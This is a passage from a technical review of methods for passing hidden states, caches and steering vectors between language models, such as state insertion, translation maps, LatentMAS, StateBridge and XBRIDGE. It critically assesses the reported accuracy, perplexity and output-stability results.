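Shi and colleagues attribute the failure of this insertion to the loss of the receiver's own last-token state. They set the state at one position to zero in Llama-3.1-8B and measured the drop in accuracy on multiple-choice questions. The last position mattered most in the later layers, where Ramesh and Li overwrite it. Shi and colleagues instead leave the receiver's states in place and give its attention blocks extra entries from the sender's attention blocks. With entries from half of the layers, this method scored 0.62 on Countries, the same as one model given both prompts.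 The sender had therefore computed information that the receiver could use but that inserting a single hidden state did not transfer.

Their results also contain a likely case of broken output. When they passed states between two different fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, replacement scored 0.00 on all eight tasks. One of these tasks, TMATH, consists of mathematical problems and is scored by the share of a reference text that the output reproduces in the right order. The receiver scores 0.35 on it without communication. A fluent but wrong solution would still share some ordinary words with the reference, so a score of 0.00 suggests that the output was empty or garbled. Shi and colleagues report only scores, so it's unclear whether the receiver stopped at once, looped or wrote nonsense. With two identical copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, replacement left the TMATH score at 0.32, the same as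 without communication, so replacement doesn't always cause this collapse in Qwen models.

### Different models

Ramesh and Li also inserted states from Llama-3.2-3B into Llama-3.1-8B. Both models receive the same question in these tests, so the sender has no extra facts to contribute, only its own processing of the question. Because the sender's vector has fewer dimensions, part of the receiver's state stays in place. Neither model would compute the resulting hybrid from text, so the argument that replacement yields a native vector no longer applies.

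Replacement nevertheless raised the receiver's score on all seven tasks. The score rose from 65 to 85 per cent on high-school psychology, from 50 to 78 on college biology, and from 60 to 64 on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems. A trained translation map between the two models raised four of the seven scores further but lowered the other three.

It is less clear that the gains come from the sender's information. The paper has no control with a random vector or a state from a different question, and the receiver samples its answers, so some would change even without the insertion. In one printed example, a party has 16 invited guests and 0.75 gift bags for each, a figure that already allows for absences. Alone, both models subtract the absent guests again and get 9 bags. After the insertion, the receiver correctly gets 12 bags, costing $24. Since the sender had made the same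 mistake, its state may have helped only by disrupting the receiver's usual reasoning.

Results were more mixed across six pairs of models, including pairs from different families, tested without a translation map. In the Biographies task, the model writes a short biography of a computer scientist, and a judge model checks it against a list of facts. With Gemma-2-2B as sender and Gemma-2-9B as receiver, the Biographies score fell from the receiver's own 94.6 to 88.1, while the GSM8K score rose from 80 to 90 per cent. With Qwen-2.5-1.5B as sender and Gemma-2-2B as receiver, Biographies fell from 83.0 to 73.0, while GSM8K rose from 45 to 55 per cent.

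The lower Biographies scores have at least two possible causes. Both senders had less information about the subjects than their receivers did, so the inserted states may have carried worse information. The insertion may also have damaged the receiver's own recall. The choice of layer could have contributed, because layer 26 is the last layer of Gemma-2-2B, while Gemma-2-9B has 42 layers. A state ready to be turned into a next token would then enter the receiver 16 layers before its end.

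Ramesh and Li looked for a link between these results and the resemblance of the two models' states. They recorded states from both models on 3,072 sentences, put them in matrices X and Y, and computed

similarity = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖X‖² ‖Y‖²)

where ‖·‖² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Pairs with higher similarity gained more on Biographies. There are only six pairs, and the paper measures the gain against the average of the sender's and receiver's separate scores. By that standard, Qwen into Gemma-2-2B counts as a gain of 1.8 points, although the receiver did 10 points worse than it would have done alone. The correlation therefore says little about when an insertion harms the receiver.

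### One position or all of them

Inserting untranslated states from another model family produced gains, though it could easily have ruined the output. Ramesh and Li propose that the receiver still works because the insertion changes only the state at its last position. They also mention that different models may learn similar representations, which would make the inserted state closer to the receiver's own.

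To test the effect of position, researchers added the 3B model's hidden states to the 8B model's at every token of the prompt. They added the states instead of replacing them because replacement at every token would discard the 8B model's computation up to that layer. The fair comparison is therefore with adding the states at the last token only.

| Task | Receiver alone | Sum, last token | Sum, all tokens |
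|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 83.9 | 79.7 | 76.0 |
| GSM8K | 60 | 66 | 62 |
| High-school psychology | 65 | 65 | 35 |
| Formal logic | 42 | 42 | 42 |
| College biology | 50 | 50 | 61 |
| Professional law | 20 | 25 | 15 |
| Public relations | 53 | 37 | 26 |

Using the sum at all positions instead of one lowered five scores, left one unchanged and raised one. The average over the seven tasks is 53 per cent for the receiver alone, 52 with the sum at one position and 45 with the sum at all positions. This fits the idea that altering only one position limits the damage, though the large fall in the public relations score shows that even one altered position can do harm.

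The position a researcher alters also matters. In a pilot for *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) inserted translated states at the first token, where these models hold a very large vector that hardly depends on the text. Replacing that vector destroyed the attention mechanism for the rest of the response. The pilot also produced repeated symbols, but these appeared without any insertion too, so a researcher who looked only at the altered runs could have wrongly blamed the insertion.

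### Coupling two models at every token

Ramesh and Li insert one state and then let the receiver continue by itself. Flamant, Ghai and Shimizu (2026), in *The Bicameral Model*, connect two models for the whole response. A primary model answers the user while an auxiliary model operates a tool such as a calculator. The two advance together, one token at a time, and at each token a trained interface passes hidden states in both directions. For a receiver state h and a sender state s, it computes

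h′ = (1 − σ)h + σf(s)

This is a form of blending in which f is a translation network and a second small network computes the sender's share, σ, from the receiver's state. In some versions, each entry of the vector has its own σ. Training changes only the interface, not the weights of either model.

Two copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct coupled in this way solved 96.5 per cent of arithmetic problems, compared with 36.2 per cent for the primary model alone. In a traced example from a simpler version without the translation network, σ towards the primary model stayed near zero until the calculator returned a result, then rose sharply. The interface learned this timing from training examples without an explicit rule.

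The coupling also lowered accuracy on GSM8K, from 49.6 per cent for the primary model alone to around 40 per cent. None of the 890 arrangements of layers that Flamant and colleagues tried matched the original score. They think the inserted signals disrupt reasoning that the model already does well. The auxiliary model is probably not the main cause, because an interface trained without it scored almost the same as the full system, at 40.9 per cent. In that control, the primary model's own states passed through both translation networks and back into the model.

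Results can also vary between training runs. On a set of logic puzzles, five runs with different random seeds averaged 64.7 per cent with a standard deviation of 6.7 points. For one version of the arithmetic system, the standard deviation was 11.8 points.

Attention carries the effects of an altered state forward, so with coupling at every token, each new token builds on the altered states of all earlier tokens in the response.

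The clearest case of out-of-distribution token behaviour in this system was the primary model producing spaces without end. During training, it sometimes had to produce spaces while the auxiliary model finished a calculation, and the result then arrived through the interface. In actual use, if the auxiliary model failed to call the calculator, no result arrived and the primary model kept producing spaces. Flamant and colleagues do not report how often this happened. To address it, they left out about one in 250 calculator calls during training, so that the primary model learned to continue with its own estimate. Leaving out more calls made the auxiliary model perform worse.

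## Translating hidden states between different models

Two models trained separately use different coordinates for their hidden states. Even if the vectors have the same number of entries, the 500th entry in one model has no particular relation to the 500th in the other. A state copied across without translation may therefore mean little to the receiver. The usual remedy is a translation map, and the simplest kind is linear:

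f(s) = Ws + b

In the map f(s) = Ws + b, s is the sender's hidden state, W is a matrix and b is a fixed offset. To find W and b, researchers run both models on the same texts, record a pair of states for each position, and choose the values that bring f(s) closest to the receiver's own state on average. They can then score the map on new texts, for example with cosine similarity or R². Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. R² is the share of the variance in the receiver's states that the map predicts. Researchers can compute both scores without inserting translated states into the receiver, so neither measures what the receiver's later layers do with those states.

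### A close match and almost no correct answers

Zhang and Xin tested both the map and the insertion, using Pythia-160M as the sender and Pythia-410M as the receiver, two small models from the same family. They took the sender's states at layer 8, translated them and inserted them at layer 16 of the receiver. Both layers are about two thirds of the way through their models. Because the models share a tokenizer, Zhang and Xin could match states token by token along the whole prompt. The linear map scored well, with an average cosine similarity of 0.97 and an R² of 0.88.

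The test had 396 questions about a short context, each of which required combining several facts. An output counted as correct if it contained the right word or phrase anywhere. Exact matching would have marked every output wrong, because the models never gave the short answer alone in any condition.

| What the researchers did to the receiver | Outputs containing the answer (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.84 |
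| Gave it the sender's message as text | 8.33 |
| Put its own states back | 8.84 |
| Added translated states weakly | 9.26 |
| Blended in 30 per cent translated states | 4.88 |
| Replaced its states with translated ones | 0.25 |
| Replaced them, after correcting the length | 0.76 |
| Replaced them with zeros | 0.25 |
| Replaced them with random vectors of normal length | 0.00 |
| Replaced them with translated states from other questions | 0.52 |

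Replacement lowered the score by 8.59 points, from 35 correct outputs to about one. Putting the receiver's own states back left the score unchanged, so the insertion code did not cause the drop. Weak addition raised the score by 0.42 points (95 per cent interval −0.42 to +1.26), which is not a clear gain.

The weak addition provides little evidence about whether translated states are useful, because at a strength of 0.01 its result was almost certain to be close to the baseline. The translated vectors would have added 1 per cent of the length of the receiver's states if they had first been scaled up to that length, and about one part in 8,000 at their original length.

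The replacement results show no sign that the sender's information reached the receiving model. With states of the right length from the right question, three of 396 outputs contained the answer. With states from other questions, two of 383 did. Zhang and Xin left out 13 questions from the second test because they had no partner of equal length. They conclude from the swapped states' low score that the remaining signal depends on having the right question's state, but a difference of one output is too small to support that.

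A gain was also unlikely because the sender was the smaller model and had no facts that the receiver lacked, as both models read the full context and question. The experiment is therefore a better test of how much damage translated states do than of how well they convey information.

### Vectors eighty times too short

The translated vectors had an average length of 0.85, while the receiver's own states had an average length of 68.7. This gap arose because Zhang and Xin scaled every target state to length one before fitting the map, so the map learned to produce vectors of roughly that length. Cosine similarity ignores length, so it could not show the gap.

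Normalisation compensates for the inserted vector's short length only at the first layer after the insertion. That layer receives the translated direction at full strength, but it adds its output to the residual stream, where the inserted vector is still short. If this output has a length of 10 and is at right angles to the inserted vector, it would turn a state of length 68.7 by 8 degrees, but it turns a vector of length 0.85 by 85 degrees. The sum then consists almost entirely of the layer's output, so later layers receive very little of the inserted vector. Replacing a state with such a short vector is therefore close to replacing it with zeros, and the two methods had the same score.

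Stretching the translated vectors to the receiver's normal length raised the score by only half a percentage point. Zhang and Xin conclude that errors in direction remained harmful and that the length gap contributed only marginally. The first conclusion follows from the result, but the second doesn't, because if the wrong direction is enough to ruin nearly every answer, correcting the length would change little even if short vectors were very harmful on their own.

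The errors in direction were larger than they might seem from a similarity of 0.97. That similarity corresponds to an angle of about 13 degrees, which separates two vectors of length 68.7 by about 16 units, or 23 per cent of their length. An error of this size occurred at a typical position in the prompt.

### How a high similarity can hide serious errors

The average similarity can be high even if the map fails on the words that matter most. For example, if the map reaches a similarity of 0.99 on 95 tokens of a 100-token prompt but only 0.6 on the five that make up the names needed for the answer, the average is still 0.97.

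Similarity can also be high because all of a model's states resemble one another. Suppose every receiver state is the sum of a shared vector of length 10 and a perpendicular vector of length 2 that depends on the text. A map that returns the shared vector for every input would reach a cosine similarity of 0.98. Zhang and Xin do not report the similarity between translated states and the receiver's states for unrelated text. That comparison would show how much of their 0.97 comes from a shared vector.

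R² normally measures how much of the variation around the average state a map predicts, so a map that ignored the text would score about zero. The reported 0.88 therefore shows that the map captured real differences between texts. But R² gives the most weight to the directions in which states vary most, which may not be the ones that determine the answer. For example, one entry of the state might take the values −10 and 10 depending on the type of word, while another takes the values −1 and 1 depending on whether the answer is "Rome" or "Oslo". A map that predicts the first entry perfectly and always sets the second to zero would have an R² of 0.99, but its output would not distinguish "Rome" from "Oslo".

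A translated state can be close enough to the correct one to identify its text even when it fails to reproduce most of the variation in the target model's states. Kim, Mun and Han (2026), in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, fitted linear maps from the states of several models to those of Llama-3.2-3B. For four of these models, the closest of 4,096 Llama states to the translated state was the one for the same text at least 98.6 per cent of the time. Yet the same maps explained only 36 to 44 per cent of the variance in Llama's states.

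### What the Pythia experiment leaves open

The receiver answered fewer than 9 per cent of the questions even without interference. A stronger receiver might make better use of a translated state, or recover better from a bad one. The experiment also covers only one pair of models, one type of task and one layer in each model.

The experiment is also a poor test for repetition. While the receiver generated text, a repetition penalty of 1.3 made tokens already in the text less likely, and the program banned any three-token sequence from appearing twice. If the altered states pushed the receiver towards a loop, these rules would have forced it to write something else. The paper reports neither next-token probabilities nor perplexity, so the kind of failure behind the low scores is unknown.

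Some indirect evidence suggests that the text changed a great deal. Zhang and Xin examined 65 outputs that an older, looser rule had counted as correct. In 31 of them, the answer appeared only as part of another word, and in 29 the output mentioned it by accident. Only five answered the question, and all five came from the runs with a text message. Much of the 8.84 per cent baseline may therefore consist of names from the context that the receiver happened to repeat. Replacement removed nearly all of these names too, so the receiver had probably stopped writing about the context. It is unclear whether it wrote fluently about something else or produced nonsense.

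### A fluent paragraph from larger models

Yang and Eshraghian report a much better result with larger models and a gentler intervention. They translated states from Llama-2-7B to Mistral-7B-Instruct with a nonlinear network that compresses each vector from 4,096 entries to 512, processes it and expands it again. The translated vectors had an average cosine similarity of only 0.54. Early in the response, and only then, they blended these vectors into Mistral's states at 30 per cent, in the last three layers and at the last three token positions.

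In each of five tests, the sender got a detailed prompt and the receiver got a few keywords. For example, the sender's prompt was a request for a basic explanation of machine learning with examples from industry, while the receiver's was just "machine learning". Without the insertion, the receiver wrote a textbook definition. With it, the receiver wrote a fluent paragraph about uses in hospitals, online shops and factories, which fits the sender's prompt better.

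This is the only altered output the paper prints. Mistral might also have written about applications if it had been run again without the insertion, and the paper reports no control with a random vector or a vector from another topic. The abstract states that the insertion did not destabilise the logits and that code, formatting and arithmetic mostly survived, but the paper gives no measurements of logits, KL divergence or perplexity, and no scores for the surviving abilities. The evidence for stability is therefore one readable paragraph and the researchers' own judgement of a few others.

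The closest match in the Pythia experiment is the 30 per cent blend, which cut the number of correct outputs by almost half. But the two experiments differ in too many ways for either to refute the other. Zhang and Xin altered the receiver along the whole prompt, with a third of its layers left to run. Yang and Eshraghian altered three positions near the end of a model 17 times as large. The measures also differ. One experiment counted correct answers and the other compared the content of a few texts, which can read well even if their facts are wrong.

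The 30 per cent share may matter less than these other differences. If a translated vector is as long as the receiver's state and has a cosine similarity of 0.54 with it, a 30 per cent blend turns the state by about 16 degrees. That is slightly more than the average error of 13 degrees that remained after Zhang and Xin corrected the length. On these assumptions, a similar change in angle ruined the answers in one set-up but left readable text in the other.

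The Pythia result is stronger evidence for what it covers, because it has hundreds of questions and controls for several explanations. It shows that a well-fitted map can do severe damage. Yang and Eshraghian show that text can remain readable with a translated state present, but they don't show how often this happens or whether the sender's information caused the change in topic.

### Measuring the next token after translation

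Kim and colleagues measured token probabilities after inserting translated states. They trained a shared 3,072-dimensional space for several models, with an encoder that maps each model's states into this space and a decoder that maps them back out. To translate a state, they encoded it from the sending model and decoded it as a state of the receiving model.

Before encoding, the program rescales each entry of the state and then whitens the result, which gives the main directions of variation roughly equal weight. During training, an error in a direction with little variation therefore counts about as much as one in a direction with a lot. This addresses the weakness of R² in the Rome and Oslo example. The decoder reverses these steps and restores the receiver's normal scale, so the vectors don't end up far too short as they did in the Pythia experiment.

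Kim and colleagues tested every pair of models on 1,000 passages from a held-out text. After both models read a passage, the program replaced the receiver's state at the last token, halfway through its layers, and the receiver predicted the next token. The researchers recorded how often the most probable token stayed the same and how much the average surprisal of the real next token changed. The table gives the range over four senders for each receiver, with two comparisons: the receiver's own state after encoding and decoding, and a state of zeros.

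| Receiver | Same top token, translated state (%) | Same top token, own state (%) | Change in surprisal, translated state (nats) | Change in surprisal, zeros (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78–79 | 97 | −0.02 to +0.07 | +4.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 85–87 | 98 | +0.01 to +0.06 | +6.8 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 82–84 | 97 | +0.03 to +0.07 | +6.6 |
| Falcon3-3B | 85–88 | 98 | −0.02 to −0.01 | +8.7 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 72–78 | 92 | +0.27 to +0.38 | +4.5 |

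For the first four receivers, the translated state raised perplexity by at most 7 per cent, while substituting zeros increased it more than a hundredfold. For OLMo, the translated state raised perplexity by 31 to 46 per cent. OLMo's states have 4,096 entries and must pass through a space with only 3,072 dimensions, and Kim and colleagues added the model after they had trained and frozen that shared space.

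The most probable token changed in 12 to 28 per cent of cases. Since the average surprisal hardly rose for four of the receivers, most of the new tokens were probably reasonable alternatives. But this average, like perplexity, can hide rare failures. An increase of 5 nats in one passage out of 100 would raise the average by only 0.05 nats, and the paper doesn't report how the change in surprisal varied between passages.

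The test also provides little evidence about communication, because both models had read the same text and the best possible translation was the state that the receiver already had. Llama and Qwen agreed on the next token in 67.2 per cent of passages when run separately and in 67.8 per cent when Qwen received Llama's translated state, so Llama's own next-token preferences had almost no effect on Qwen's predictions. A test in which only the sender has the information needed to answer would show whether new information can pass through the map with as little disruption.

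A few longer outputs also show the receiving model's usual behaviour persisting. When the prompt was a sentence to complete about which AI model it is, Qwen with a state from Llama still gave its own name. Llama with a state from Qwen generated a denial that it was an AI model, followed by a statement that it was a language model. This contradiction is not clear evidence of damage from the transferred state, because the unaltered Llama also generated a denial that it was an AI model, followed by a statement that it was human.

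It is unclear why this translation did so much less harm than the one in Zhang and Xin. In addition to whitening and restoring the scale, Kim and colleagues altered only one position, used larger models and trained on 1.4 million text positions. No experiment varies these factors one at a time.

They also chose models that were easy to align. Of nine candidates for translation to and from Llama-3.2-3B, they rejected five whose translated states identified the right text less than 5 per cent of the time, including Mistral-7B at 2.6 per cent. That test used a linear map and a newer Llama model than Yang and Eshraghian used, so it doesn't rule out their nonlinear translation, but it suggests that Yang and Eshraghian picked a difficult pair. The small changes in surprisal may not hold for other pairs of models.

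### Carrying steering vectors from one model to another

A steering vector is easier to transfer than a complete state, because the receiver keeps its own state and the translated vector is only added to it. The map's offset also drops out. For a steering vector v and a linear map f,

f(s + v) − f(s) = Wv

so only the matrix W matters. The researcher then chooses the steering strength for the receiver, which takes care of any mismatch in length. An error in direction can still make the vector less effective or add unwanted changes.

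Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, built their map from unembedding vectors, without recording any hidden states. They took the vectors of 100,000 tokens in two models with the same vocabulary and found the matrix that best maps one set onto the other. They used this matrix to transfer steering vectors between Llama 3 models of different sizes and between GPT-2 models. In most cases, the transferred vectors changed the receiving model's choices between two prepared answers much as its own vectors did. In GPT-2, the transferred vectors also reduced toxic language in freely generated text.

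The paper doesn't measure fluency, but it lists the tokens whose unembedding vectors lie closest to each steering vector. Adding the vector tends to make these tokens more likely. The closest tokens to a vector for preferring immediate rewards, transferred from the 8B to the 3B Llama model, include "simpler" and "immediate", but also "inicial", which is not an English word. A transferred toxicity vector in GPT-2 is close to insults and also to strings of dollar signs and semicolons. Odd tokens like these are plausible candidates for out-of-distribution output at high strength, though nobody checked whether they appeared. Some of the models' own vectors also have odd neighbours, such as the fragments "ikk" and "imity", so the transfer isn't necessarily the cause.

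How well a transferred vector works also depends on what it is for. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) found that transferred vectors could make a model answer in a chosen language, but they worked well only for some languages, tending to do better with more common ones. Vectors for following formatting instructions had weaker effects.

A weaker vector can lead to more unusual output if the researcher raises its strength to compensate. Sadeghi and Becker provide numbers for estimating this increase. They fitted linear maps between Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B on neutral text and transferred vectors for truthfulness and positive sentiment. At equal KL divergence on neutral sentences, the transferred vectors had 44 to 93 per cent of the effect of the receiving model's own vectors.

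For small interventions, the effect grows roughly in proportion to the strength, while KL divergence grows with its square. A transferred vector with half the effect would therefore need twice the strength to produce the full effect, and would cause about four times the divergence. A vector with 44 per cent of the effect would cause about five times the divergence, and one with 93 per cent only 1.2 times. These are estimates from the reported ratios, since Sadeghi and Becker did not increase the strengths to match the effects.

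Part of the loss may arise because the maps fit neutral text better than the text they are meant for. They explained 48 to 70 per cent of the variance on neutral sentences, but only 13 to 47 per cent on the texts about truthfulness and sentiment. A researcher who checked the maps only on neutral text would overestimate their quality for the intended use.

*PRISM* (Bonás, Almeida and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct evidence on side effects. The researchers took steering vectors that influence how models call software tools and mapped them from smaller models to larger ones in the Qwen, Ministral and Llama families. At the chosen steering strengths, the larger models' accuracy on 914 ordinary tasks that require a tool changed by between −2.19 and +0.11 percentage points.

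These changes are small partly because of how Bonás and colleagues chose the strengths. In separate trials, they rejected any strength that lowered tool-use accuracy by more than five points. They also rejected any that raised the rate of malformed, truncated or unreadable tool calls by more than five points, or the rate of outputs with excessive repetition or unprintable characters. The final figures therefore show that usable strengths exist, but not how often a transferred vector breaks the output at higher strengths.

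Controls in Qwen3.5-27B show how much the vector's direction matters. The transferred vector lowered accuracy by 2.19 points. Three random vectors of the same length lowered it by 3.8 to 7.3 points, and a vector computed from the training examples with their labels shuffled lowered it by 25.4 points. The comparison favours the transferred vector, because Bonás and colleagues chose the strength to suit that vector and did not adjust it for the others. Even so, the shuffled-label vector did far more damage than random vectors of equal length, so neither its length nor the fact that it was built from real hidden states made it safe to add.

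## Feeding final hidden states back in as input

A hidden state can be unsuitable as input even for the model that produced it. In "The Colosseum is in", the final-layer state at "in" is used to predict "Rome", whereas the first layer is trained on embeddings of tokens already in the text. Some methods skip choosing a token and feed the final state directly into the first layer. This keeps information that a single token discards, such as how probable "Italy" was, but gives the first layer a vector unlike any it received in training.

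The mismatch includes length. *StateBridge* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Qwen3-4B the average final state is about 140 times as long as the average token embedding. When such a long vector enters the residual stream, the outputs of the early layers hardly change its direction. In the Pythia experiment, by contrast, the inserted vectors were about 80 times too short.

### LatentMAS and its map from output to input

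*Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes LatentMAS, a system in which several copies of one model work on a problem together. One version has a planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver, and only the solver writes text. Each of the others receives the question and its own instructions, then runs for up to 80 steps. The final hidden state from each step, after a correction, becomes the input to the next.

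The agents pass each other their key-value caches instead of passing these final states directly. The cache stores the key and value that attention computes for each position at every layer, which avoids computing them again. The keys help determine how much of each value later positions take in. LatentMAS puts the sender's whole cache in front of the receiver's. Because both agents have the same weights, the receiver gets exactly what it would have computed from the same inputs. The transfer therefore adds no mismatch, unlike inserting a state halfway through another model, but the cache also carries any damage that the fed-back states caused.

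Zou and colleagues name out-of-distribution activations as the risk of feeding final states back in. Their correction multiplies each final state h by a matrix W_a:

e = hW_a, with W_a ≈ W_out⁺W_in

W_in is the embedding matrix and W_out the unembedding matrix, each with one row per token. W_out⁺ is the pseudoinverse of W_out, the closest equivalent of an inverse for a non-square matrix. The idea is to treat the final state as a sum of unembedding vectors and replace each with the same token's embedding.

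Suppose a vocabulary has only two tokens, with these vectors:

| Token | Unembedding | Embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Rome | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Oslo | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |

W_a has to turn (1, 0) into (0, 1), so its first row is (0, 1). It also has to turn (1, 1) into (1, 0). Multiplying (1, 1) by W_a adds its two rows, so the second row must be (1, 0) − (0, 1) = (1, −1).

The final state (4, 1) is the unembedding of "Oslo" plus three times that of "Rome". The map turns it into 4 × (0, 1) + 1 × (1, −1) = (1, 3), which is the same combination of their embeddings. This vector has a length of 3.2, while each embedding has a length of 1, so the full formula also divides by β, the length of the final state relative to an average embedding. Here β is 4.1, and the result is (0.24, 0.73), with a length of 0.77.

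The mapping also has a weakness, because the weights that build a state out of unembedding vectors are not the probabilities that the state produces. In the example, the state (4, 1) gives "Rome" a logit of 4 and "Oslo" a logit of 5, so the model would predict "Oslo" with a probability of 73 per cent, yet the mapped vector is three parts "Rome" to one part "Oslo". Even a mixture with weights that matched the probabilities would be unusual input, because ordinary text supplies one token embedding at each position.

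A real vocabulary has far more tokens than a hidden state has entries, so no matrix can satisfy all of them. Zou and colleagues choose the W_a that minimises the total squared error ‖βW_out W_a − W_in‖². Setting the derivative to zero gives

W_a = (1/β)(W_outᵀW_out + λI)⁻¹W_outᵀW_in

where a small λ keeps the inverse stable. Rare tokens count as much as common ones in this fit. Some models use a single table for both embedding and unembedding. There the matrices cancel almost completely, and W_a does little more than change the state's length.

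### How much harm uncorrected states do

Adding the map raised accuracy by 2.3 to 5.3 per cent on three benchmarks. Uncorrected final states therefore reduced accuracy but left most answers intact. In plots for Qwen3-8B, the uncorrected states lie in a different region from the input embeddings, while the corrected states lie among them. These plots reduce thousands of dimensions to a few, so they can't show whether the later layers process the corrected states normally.

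Another comparison suggests that the corrected states helped overall in this model. When the agents reasoned in ordinary text and passed on only their caches, they solved 90.1 per cent of GSM8K problems. With fed-back states as well, they solved 93.8 per cent.

Zou and colleagues print only one faulty output, and it is fluent. In the word problem, a single sentence says that a doll costs as much as three action figures and that a red car costs $4. The agents added the car's price to the doll's, getting $19 instead of $15 for the doll and $54 instead of $50 in total. The sentence is missing a comma, which could mislead any model that reads the problem as text, so the error is not evidence of damaged hidden states.

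The evidence comes from a "debug mode", in which each agent also writes text from the same context. In 18 of 20 problems with a wrong final answer, this text also contained an error. But the text is a parallel attempt at the task, not a translation of the fed-back states, so a hard problem could cause both errors.

Peng and colleagues tested LatentMAS with OLMo3-7B-Think, and it averaged 55.1 per cent on five benchmarks, compared with 71.8 per cent for a single agent. On MBPP+, a set of Python programming tasks, LatentMAS solved 42.3 per cent and the single agent 66.7 per cent. They suggest that differences in layer structure between models break compatibility, but all the agents in a run were copies of one model, so the sender and receiver had the same layers. The map may work poorly for OLMo, or the cache code may have a bug. The paper reports only task scores for these runs, so it is unknown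 whether the solver wrote broken text or ordinary wrong answers.

### StateBridge and its three corrections

StateBridge sends the final states themselves. The sender writes a message as text, and the program keeps the final states of its last 64 tokens. It also looks up the embeddings of those tokens, which serve as the target for three corrections:

1. An orthogonal map moves the states towards the embeddings. The program centres both sets of vectors on zero and whitens them, so that no direction dominates. It then finds the rotation that brings them closest together, and restores the embeddings' original average and spread.
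2. Length calibration gives every vector the average length of a token embedding.
3. Anchoring moves each vector 30 per cent of the way towards the nearest embedding in the vocabulary.

The receiver gets the 64 corrected vectors in front of its prompt. Peng and colleagues removed or replaced each part in Qwen3-4B. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on school science (ARC-C), medical exam questions (MedQA), maths (GSM8K) and two sets of programming tasks.

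| Message | ARC-C | MedQA | GSM8K | MBPP+ | HumanEval+ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, single agent | 89.2 | 47.7 | 82.4 | 63.5 | 75.0 | 71.6 |
| Text | 90.0 | 65.3 | 89.8 | 69.8 | 79.7 | 78.9 |
| Full StateBridge | 93.7 | 70.3 | 89.8 | 75.9 | 82.3 | 82.4 |
| Ordinary linear map | 93.0 | 68.0 | 88.6 | 61.5 | 63.6 | 74.9 |
| No length calibration | 90.9 | 68.0 | 87.1 | 71.7 | 79.9 | 79.5 |
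| No anchoring | 91.7 | 66.7 | 88.9 | 73.0 | 80.5 | 80.2 |
| Random noise | 32.2 | 30.7 | 84.5 | 48.2 | 48.2 | 48.8 |

Random noise greatly lowered scores on four of the five benchmarks. On the multiple-choice questions, the agents scored close to what they would get by guessing among four options. On GSM8K, however, they still did slightly better than a single agent, so the noise can't have made the model incapable of writing coherent text. It may instead have led the model to give its choice in a form the scoring program did not recognise, or to answer a different question. The paper does not include any of these outputs.

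Peng and colleagues say the rotation preserves the distances between the sender's states, which an ordinary linear map distorts, but this is doubtful given their own equations. In a two-token message, centring places the two states opposite each other, and likewise the two embeddings. Whitening then gives both pairs the same length, so a rotation can map one pair exactly onto the other. Restoring the embeddings' average and spread gives back the two original token embeddings, whatever the sender's states were.

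The same happens with 64 tokens in a space of thousands of dimensions, because whitening generally leaves every pair of states equally far apart, so the rotation has no pattern of distances to preserve. A small constant in the whitening step makes the match approximate, but the receiver should still get something close to the last 64 tokens of the message as ordinary text. That would explain why the vectors cause so little disruption, but not why they beat a text message, or why the ordinary linear map did so much worse on programming even though the paper proves that it also approaches the token embeddings when its regularisation is weak.

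The test without length calibration is also milder than it looks, because the map has already restored the embeddings' spread. Removing the calibration therefore doesn't give the receiver vectors 140 times too long, so the 2.9-point drop is only weak evidence of what such vectors would do.

The evidence for anchoring is weak. Averaged over the five benchmarks, the score is 80.2 without anchoring, 79.6 at 10 per cent, 80.8 at 20, 82.4 at 30, 81.2 at 40 and 80.7 at 60. Only 30 per cent, the setting Peng and colleagues adopted, stands out, and these differences could be mostly noise.

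### When the context arrives but the name does not

In Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *XBRIDGE*, the difficulty is getting the exact name across. The sender, Llama-3.1-8B, reads a passage, and the receiver, Qwen2.5-7B, gets only a question about it. Feeding Llama's final states to Qwen as input would give it out-of-distribution vectors, so the researchers trained a bridge of four extra attention modules inside Qwen. These modules draw on Llama's states and add the result to Qwen's own:

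h′ = h + tanh(a)A

A is what a module retrieves, and the learned number a sets how much of it to add. Both models' original weights stay fixed.

The models also split text differently. Llama has a single token for "199", while Qwen uses one for each digit. Mistral-7B, another sender in the study, has a token for "Angeles", which Qwen splits into "An", "ge" and "les". XBridge therefore has a second channel, which converts the passage's tokens into Qwen's, looks up their embeddings in Qwen's table and puts those embeddings in front of the question.

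The researchers tested each channel on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts. The F1 score measures word overlap with the correct answer.

| What Qwen received besides the question | F1 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 24.6 |
| Bridge only | 30.3 |
| Converted tokens only | 56.5 |
| Both | 78.8 |
| The passage as ordinary text | 78.4 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that the bridge alone transmits context but loses the identity of rare names and numbers. To see which channel determines the name, they replaced the answer in 100 passages with an unrelated one, for example changing "Christopher Nolan" to "Bong Joon Ho". They then gave the altered passage to one channel at a time. When only the converted tokens came from the altered passage, Qwen gave the new name 37 times and the original 5 times. When only the bridge used the altered passage, Qwen never gave the new name and gave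 the original 45 times, the same as with no alteration.

This test shows that the tokens override the bridge when the two disagree, but it doesn't show that the bridge carries no names when used alone. The bridge alone may have scored low because training always included the converted tokens, so it was never trained to work without them. This explanation applies only if the researchers didn't retrain the bridge without the tokens, and the paper doesn't state whether they did.

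Different tokenizers can't explain much of the failure either. In the HotpotQA passages, 97.1 per cent of Llama's tokens had an exact match in Qwen's vocabulary, and the exceptions were mostly numbers with several digits. Most names therefore had the same tokens in both models. More likely, the failure occurs because a hidden state can describe a film director in context without specifying which director.

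Next-token measurements are consistent with these results. The full system gave the correct answer token an average probability of 0.752, compared with 0.635 to 0.662 in four other conditions, including one with no message. The paper doesn't report this figure for the bridge alone, so the claim that the bridge loses names rests on the F1 score and the name swaps. Neither shows how far the correct name fell in Qwen's next-token distribution.

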